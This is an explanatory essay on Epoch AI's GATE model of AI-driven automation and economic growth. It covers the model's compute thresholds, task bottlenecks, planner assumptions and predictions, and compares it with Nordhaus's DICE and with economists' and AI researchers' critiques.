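The default of 10^36.5 comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated the compute needed to train human-level AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model used the same method. Because the estimate is so uncertain, GATE lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41, and this choice also changes the point where automation picks up. With the default value and maximum inference, AI starts automating tasks beyond the first 10% once the largest training run has grown about 230-fold. The required growth is only sixfold if full automation needs 10^33, but 24,000-fold if it needs 10^41.

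The evidence for the gap fraction is also weak, as Erdil and colleagues acknowledge. They started from forecasts of substantial automation within a decade. At the current pace, the largest training run would grow by a factor of 100,000 in that time, to about 10^30.5. With a gap fraction of 0.55, further automation starts at that size. But this calibration ignores the extra inference, which lowers the required training run to about 10^28.1, a size AI developers would reach in under five years at the same pace.

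### Digital workers

Being able to automate a task is not enough, because the planner also needs compute to run AI on it. GATE measures this in "digital workers". The number on a task is the inference compute assigned to it divided by the compute that one worker needs, which in a year is

10^(15 + 9i) · max(1, training the task calls for / largest training run)²

where i is the task's place in line, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The first factor is the minimum. For the easiest task it is 10^15 FLOP, based on software that reads printed characters, and for the hardest it is 10^24, based on an estimate for the human brain with a margin added. The second factor is the penalty for using inference to make up for missing training.

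The hardest task within reach of the 10^31 run is at i = 0.55. The penalty there is the full 10^5, so one digital worker needs about 10^24.9 FLOP a year. GATE starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, which would support about 1,200 workers if all of it were used on this task. After enough training to remove the penalty, the same compute would support about 120 million. A larger training run therefore makes more hard tasks possible to automate and reduces the compute needed to perform them.

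Golub questioned this part of GATE, since the largest AI models usually cost the most per unit of text. They may still be cheaper per finished task if they solve it more directly, but he wanted an explicit argument. He also objected to the idea that labor accumulates in GATE, because people can switch copies of an AI model on and off at will. In his view, algorithms and specialized capital accumulate instead. His description is more accurate, but adopting it wouldn't change the equations.

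In GATE, a digital worker adds exactly as much as a human worker on any task that AI can do, including physical tasks, for which the model requires no robots. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), lists this among the model's unrealistic assumptions.

### From automated tasks to output

Human and digital workers together make up effective labor, E, which combines with ordinary capital, K:

Y = A · E^0.65 · K^0.35

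E = [average over all tasks of (workers on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A is total factor productivity (TFP), which GATE holds constant. In the model, AI speeds up invention only in chips and algorithms, and raises output by adding workers. Erdil and colleagues left out AI's effect on other research partly because including it could make growth infinite, which their method for solving the model cannot easily handle.

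The substitution parameter, ρ, is −0.65, so tasks that AI cannot yet do create a bottleneck. Erdil and colleagues took this value from the middle of a range of estimates for the US economy. Those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labor, not how easily one task replaces another.

To see how tight the bottleneck is, start with people spread evenly over all tasks and no AI. Then add unlimited digital workers on 30% of tasks and keep capital fixed. If the displaced workers stay idle, the other 70% of tasks have as many workers as before. Infinitely many workers raised to a negative power add nothing to the average, so

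E = 0.7^(1/−0.65) = 1.73

and output rises to 1.73^0.65, or 1.43 times its original level. If the displaced workers move, each remaining task has 1/0.7 times as many people. E is then 2.47 and output is 1.80 times its original level. The same calculation with other shares gives the following limits.

| Tasks with unlimited AI labor | Output limit, displaced workers idle | Output limit, displaced workers move |
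|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times | 1.80 times |
| 55% | 2.2 times | 3.7 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 14 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 140 times |

At each stage of automation, the bottleneck limits the level of output, while the growth rate depends on how quickly automation moves to the next stage. If AI goes from performing 30% of tasks to 55% in five years and displaced workers move to other tasks, the limit rises by about 16% a year. If the same step takes 25 years, the limit rises by 3% a year, close to the world economy's recent growth. Output can therefore grow very fast despite a strong bottleneck, provided automation keeps advancing and there is enough compute to approach the limit.

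These limits assume that capital is fixed, so they are too low for anything but the short run. If capital grows in proportion to output, the limit of 1.80 rises to 2.47. Once AI can do every task, the planner can expand both labor and capital by investing, and doubling both doubles output. Diminishing returns then no longer slow growth, although limits on chips and on the heat that computers release still do. Users can add an input that nobody can produce, such as land, but its default weight is zero.

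### The planner's choices

GATE's planner maximizes welfare with the same utility curvature as in DICE-2016, an η of 1.45, but with a time preference, β, of 5% instead of 1.5%. Erdil and colleagues based the 5% on the rates at which governments discount future goods. Those rates correspond to r, which already includes the effect of growth, but GATE applies the 5% to welfare and then adds the effect of growth. At 2% growth, r is 5% + 1.45 × 2%, or 7.9%, compared with 4.4% on Nordhaus's values. This makes the planner considerably less patient than the government rates imply.

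Each year the planner chooses how to divide output among its five uses and how to divide compute between training and inference. Each set of shares must add up to one, so the planner has five independent numbers to choose each year. GATE simulates about 160 years to produce results for the first 80, so a solution consists of about 800 numbers.

No formula gives the best 800 numbers, so a computer finds them by gradient descent, the method also used to train AI models. It starts with a guess, calculates the resulting welfare, changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises welfare, and repeats this until welfare stops rising. It uses formulas for the smaller choices, such as how to divide inference compute and workers among tasks.

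The search can stop at a plan that is better than its close neighbors but not the best overall. It can also stall when consumption is so high that more of it hardly changes welfare. GATE checks for the first problem by comparing the result with a much simpler plan, and for the second by solving the model again with a utility formula that flattens less at high consumption. These checks reduce the risk of error but don't remove it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member described the method as "some clunky variant of gradient descent" and warned that the optional add-ons can make simulations especially unstable.

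### Three optional add-ons

By default, the planner has perfect foresight, as in DICE, and knows that AI will eventually be able to do everything. The planner also counts every benefit of research, including those that a company would lose to its competitors. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the developers introduced three add-ons because the default version produced implausibly fast growth.

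The first, the R&D wedge, makes the planner undervalue research. With the default wedge of 8, the planner expects each research budget to achieve what an eighth of the money really would. Because λ is 0.14, dividing spending by 8 lowers the expected growth in efficiency by only about a quarter. According to the paper, the planner commits to a plan based on this underestimate, and GATE then simulates the plan with the true returns. Epoch AI's documentation describes the wedge as lowering the true returns too, which would slow progress more.

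The second add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Suppose the planner assigns a 50% chance to automation stopping at half of all tasks, 30% to it stopping at 80%, and 20% to it reaching all of them. Once AI passes the halfway point, the planner rules out the first possibility. The paper's formula then scales up the other two in proportion, to 60% and 40%. (The documentation uses the same example but splits the lost 50% evenly, giving 55% and 45%.) While the uncertainty remains, the planner invests less because some of the money may be wasted. In the simulation, automation always continues to the highest level that the planner considered possible.

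The third add-on ties people to their original tasks, which gives the lower limits in the table above. In the default, people change tasks instantly and at no cost. Neither extreme is realistic, but comparing them shows how much the ability to change jobs matters. Potlogea and Ho also ran all three add-ons together, with a wedge of 10 and a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks.

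## What GATE predicts and which inherited assumptions its critics dispute

With its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Growth passes 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and becomes explosive (above 30% a year) when AI can do 50–70% of them. To achieve this growth, the model's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho, who reported these results, had expected the model to produce explosive growth, but its speed surprised them.

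The bottleneck formula helps explain the speed. If displaced workers can move to other tasks and ordinary capital is fixed, extending unlimited AI labor from 10% of tasks to 30% raises the limit on output by about half. Growth of 23% a year also raises output by about half in two years, so an economy that automates those tasks within two years can grow at that rate despite the bottleneck.

Potlogea and Ho then tried to slow the growth that GATE predicts. With all three add-ons, growth still reached 12%, about the peak rate of East Asian economies in the 20th century, when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. The R&D wedge alone hardly changed initial investment, but the wedge and investor uncertainty together cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%.

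### The predictions and actual events

Epoch AI's documentation describes these results as conditional forecasts, which depend on the model's assumptions and are not what Epoch AI expects to happen. Epoch AI considers the numbers much less reliable than the broad patterns. Potlogea and Ho think 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely.

World economic growth has not sped up so far. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1% for 2026. It forecasts 3.4% for 2027, according to Nordqvist's *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (2026). The IMF credits the AI boom with offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas. That boost comes from demand for chips and equipment, whereas growth in GATE comes from AI doing people's work.

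The economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell imagines that AI able to do all non-physical work arrives immediately. He assumes it could take over perhaps a quarter of all work without new equipment. To produce such growth, companies would have to hand over all of that quarter by 2027, and there would be no time for the extra output to pay for more machines. Reading the GATE paper left both estimates almost unchanged.

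Actual investment is even further from the model's predictions than actual growth is. The *GATE* paper estimates that the major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024, or 0.2% of world output. If that had grown tenfold by 2026, it would still be less than a tenth of the $25 trillion the planner spends in 2025. Potlogea and Ho compare the planner's spending with the $500 billion plan for Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, which is fifty times smaller. The *GATE* paper also puts the world's total saving at about 27% of output, so the planner's AI budget would take nearly all of it unless people consumed less.

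Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They point out that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI after full automation. That would attract private investors, but GATE models a planner who maximizes total welfare and so gains only from extra output, not from income passing from workers to the owners of chips.

They consider other explanations, including expected regulation, taxes on AI profits, the cost of automating physical work, and flaws in GATE that investors can see. They could not identify the main one. Until someone does, the gap is at least as much a reason to doubt the model as to invest more.

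### What GATE shares with DICE

| | DICE | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Process linked to the economy | Carbon emissions and warming | AI compute and automation |
| Who decides | One planner with foresight | One planner with foresight |
| Time preference, β | 1.5% (2016 version) | 5% |
| Utility curvature, η | 1.45 (2016 version) | 1.45 |
| TFP | Rises on a fixed path | Constant |
| Side effect that markets ignore | Harm from carbon emissions | Benefits of AI research to others (optional) |
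| Damage function | Yes | No |
| Especially uncertain relationship | Warming and lost output | Training compute and automated tasks |

DICE and GATE use the single planner differently. Nordhaus used DICE to judge existing policies by comparing their path with the planner's best path. GATE's default run has only the planner's path, which the *GATE* paper suggests may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive. The $25 trillion is therefore what a perfectly informed planner would choose to spend, and it predicts actual spending only if companies and investors behave like the planner.

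In his review for Epoch AI, Golub notes that a planner and a market reach the same result if markets are sufficiently complete and research has no side effects on others. Complete markets would let people trade every future good and insure every risk. Golub adds that good enough markets for intellectual property could, in principle, also account for the benefits of research to others.

Real AI companies are in a race, which could raise or lower investment. Several labs train similar models, so part of their spending duplicates work. Benzell would divide GATE's training compute by five to allow for five leading labs, though he accepts that this might delay progress by only a year. Golub observes that a company may overinvest to secure a future monopoly. Fradkin thinks underinvestment is the stronger force, because inventors of widely useful technologies capture only a small share of the benefits.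 The R&D wedge represents this problem, but it lowers the expected return only on research, so the planner still counts the full social benefit of every chip.

Benzell objects most strongly to how GATE models saving. GATE uses one representative household to determine saving for the whole economy, but full automation would shift the roughly two-thirds of income that workers now earn to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. Governments can also change national saving by running deficits. Benzell had advised one of GATE's developers to let users set the saving rate directly. Fradkin was less troubled because Jones's models of AI risk also use a representative household, and both hosts had found those models useful. But Jones asks what society should choose, and a representative household is better suited to that question than to forecasting what investors will do.

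A planner model also has no market prices. The GATE paper acknowledges that the model cannot track wages or interest rates. Both respond to expectations, so they could reveal errors early. Nordhaus could at least compare his planner's discount rate with the return on capital. A market version of GATE would allow a similar test long before anyone knows how much work AI can do.

### Discounting during a boom

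GATE's planner is too impatient because its β of 5% comes from rates meant for r, but the error matters less as growth rises. If consumption per person grows by 20% a year,

r = 5% + 1.45 × 20% = 34%

The 34% value for r in the boom is calculated from GATE's defaults; Epoch AI does not report it. Growth accounts for 29 of the 34 percentage points. Lowering β to 2.1% would make r equal 5% at ordinary growth of 2%, but r in the boom would still be 31%.

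With r at 34%, goods that arrive after ten years of such growth count for about 3% of their value today. Stern's values of β and η would lower r to about 20% and raise that figure to 13%. About two-thirds of this drop in r comes from his lower η, and the rest from his lower β. In a model of explosive growth, then, the value of extra consumption to rich people affects r more than the planner's weight on later generations does.

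Correcting the 5% discount rate would also widen the gap between the investment GATE predicts and actual investment, because a more patient planner would invest even more than $25 trillion in 2025.

### A model with no harm in it

Nordhaus built DICE to put a price on the harm from climate change. GATE has no damage function, and the only side effect its add-ons represent is the benefit that one developer's research brings to others.

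Golub objects that AI research also has harmful side effects that developers do not pay for, such as loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability. He therefore doubts that the world invests too little in AI research, since slowing it might be good for society. Potlogea and Ho concede that their case for more investment has to be weighed against such harms, but GATE provides no way to do this.

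This limits GATE's usefulness for policy analysis. Users can cap the size of training runs or tax chips to see how much that delays automation. But because the model includes no harms from AI, a binding cap can only make the planner worse off. GATE can estimate the economic cost of caution, but it necessarily puts the benefit at zero. Jones's risk models include a chance that AI kills everyone, but they lack GATE's account of how investment produces AI.

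Golub called taxes and subsidies the easiest extension of GATE. But choosing the right tax requires an estimate of the harm from AI, and that estimate would be based on even less evidence than Nordhaus's damage function.

### Constant productivity

DICE gets most of its growth from rising total factor productivity (TFP). GATE holds TFP constant, so it leaves out ordinary technical progress and anything AI might invent outside chips and algorithms. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that this may make its growth estimates too low.

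Fradkin gives the example of a warehouse that uses AI to decide when to run its heating and cooling, which makes the building more efficient without replacing a worker. Benzell adds that AI is most useful for tasks that machines already do, and GATE has no way to count that benefit.

Leaving out ordinary technical progress hardly affects the boom GATE predicts, because such progress adds little next to growth of 23%, but the omission matters more afterwards. Models in which AI only adds workers often predict that growth levels off once automation is complete, and the GATE paper says that testing this prediction would require a model in which AI also produces new ideas.

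TFP growth and automation may also overlap more than they do in the two models. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculated that 87% of TFP growth in US businesses from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did in 1950 but had never taken over new ones. On this account, much of the progress that DICE treats as coming from outside the model is automation. GATE's focus on automation is therefore sensible, but it leaves out all automation that does not depend on AI.

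The 87% figure needs some caution. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when machines took over each task, and they call this step heroic.

### How tight the bottlenecks are

GATE uses a single parameter, ρ, to set how easily any task can substitute for any other. Benzell and Fradkin object that this requires the same value for every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Their podcast would survive without a transcript, but a barber cannot easily skip the wash before a haircut. Fradkin notes, however, that economists routinely assume a single value. Benzell advises users to choose a ρ far below zero, because output depends most on the minority of tasks that nothing can replace.

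GATE allows values of ρ down to −5. The limits below assume that displaced workers move to other tasks and that ordinary capital is fixed.

| Tasks with unlimited AI labor | Output limit at ρ = −0.65 | Output limit at ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.80 times | 1.32 times |
| 55% | 3.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 140 times | 10 times |

Following Benzell's advice makes a large difference late in the transition and a smaller one early on. Even if no task could substitute for another, unlimited AI on 30% of tasks would let output rise by 26%, because the people who used to do those tasks could move to the others. This fits Potlogea and Ho's finding that much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration within five years.

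Golub is concerned instead that GATE holds ρ constant. An AI system that does routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a better system might supervise that professional or take the job. He considered letting ρ vary one of the changes most likely to alter GATE's predictions. The GATE paper agrees that a single constant can't fully describe the relationship between human and AI work. Neither Golub nor the paper provides measurements of how ρ changes over time, so nobody knows whether a changing ρ would speed up or slow growth.

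Jones and Tonetti reach much slower growth with a model that also has bottlenecks, which they call weak links. They simulated two futures:

- If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in US business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

Weak links constrain output in both futures, so the pace of automation must account for much of the difference between them. The pace also separates Jones and Tonetti from GATE, which already includes weak links because its ρ of −0.65 makes tasks hard to replace. GATE's planner can speed up automation by spending a quarter of world output on it, whereas Jones and Tonetti base the pace on historical data. Their approach has better evidence for the past but, like Nordhaus's singularity tests, it relies on data about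 earlier machines, which may be a poor guide to AI that can eventually do everything.

Their paper is preliminary, and people who expect faster change have criticized it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to how seriously economists take weak links. He quotes the paper's projections that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion will perhaps be detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, considers the fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, and predicts at least 30% by then because he expects automation to come sooner. Past growth accounting cannot settle this disagreement about AI's abilities.

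Weak links may also make AI more dangerous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that the large benefits will come only once AI can do nearly everything, while someone who wants to cause harm needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman only at programming could help them hack the financial system or a virology lab. If Jones is right, the harms GATE leaves out could arrive before most of the growth it predicts.

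### Superhuman AI

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticizes GATE's forecasts as too slow. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he praises how it models AI revenue paying for more chip factories. But he calls some of its assumptions fatal because they amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. He asks how much better AI would become at research as training compute grows, and whether it could build chip factories faster or even bypass the existing supply chain.

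GATE's equations support Greenblatt's point about research. In them, more capable AI speeds up progress in chips and algorithms only by making the economy richer, so they can't represent a system that does ten times as much research per dollar. Greenblatt also noted that GATE leaves out the compute used for research experiments, which he thought exceeded the compute used for either training or useful inference.

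Many AI researchers worry about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without more chips or a much larger economy. Potlogea and Ho say that GATE cannot represent this, because algorithms in the model can improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

Greenblatt tried the preset for the 95th percentile of GATE's parameters and found its trajectory much slower than the one he considers most likely. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website allows and still got 10% growth in 2030. He objected that such a tool should allow for a future with no takeoff. Both objections could be right, since GATE may overstate how quickly AI's abilities raise output while underestimating how quickly AI can improve itself.

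### Thin evidence and a split verdict

A staff member at Epoch AI says GATE has over forty parameters, and according to the GATE paper, very little evidence supports many of the important ones. DICE has a similar weakness at high temperatures, where its damage function extrapolates beyond the studies it is based on, but Nordhaus could start from measured losses at lower temperatures. Nobody has observed how much compute full automation takes, and the values GATE permits for it span a factor of 100 million.

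When Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that a parameter nobody can estimate shifts the results, but a one-year delay is small. GATE's assumption that enough compute eventually automates every task is more important, and no setting removes it.

Potlogea and Ho reply that their critics object from both directions. Skeptics say GATE leaves out robots, slow adoption and market power, while some AI researchers say it leaves out self-improvement and wider invention. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should put the chance of growth above 30% by the end of the century below 1% or above 99%.

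That conclusion is modest, and the uncertainty in the parameters supports it. But errors in opposite directions may not cancel out. GATE also assumes that AI will eventually do every task, so it is weak evidence against skeptics who doubt this. The launch post, *GATE*, promised a follow-up paper on how robust the predictions are. Potlogea and Ho's essay, published three months later, tests some of those predictions but keeps the assumption of full automation.

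The economists who reviewed GATE still found it valuable. Golub recommended publication and thought a leading economics journal might accept it. Benzell began the podcast 90% confident that such a model would be useful for planning. By the end, he and Fradkin agreed that GATE helps economists and AI researchers understand each other's assumptions, but Benzell thought it was not yet a practical tool. He wanted a version that included different kinds of households and government choices such as regulation, taxes and spending.
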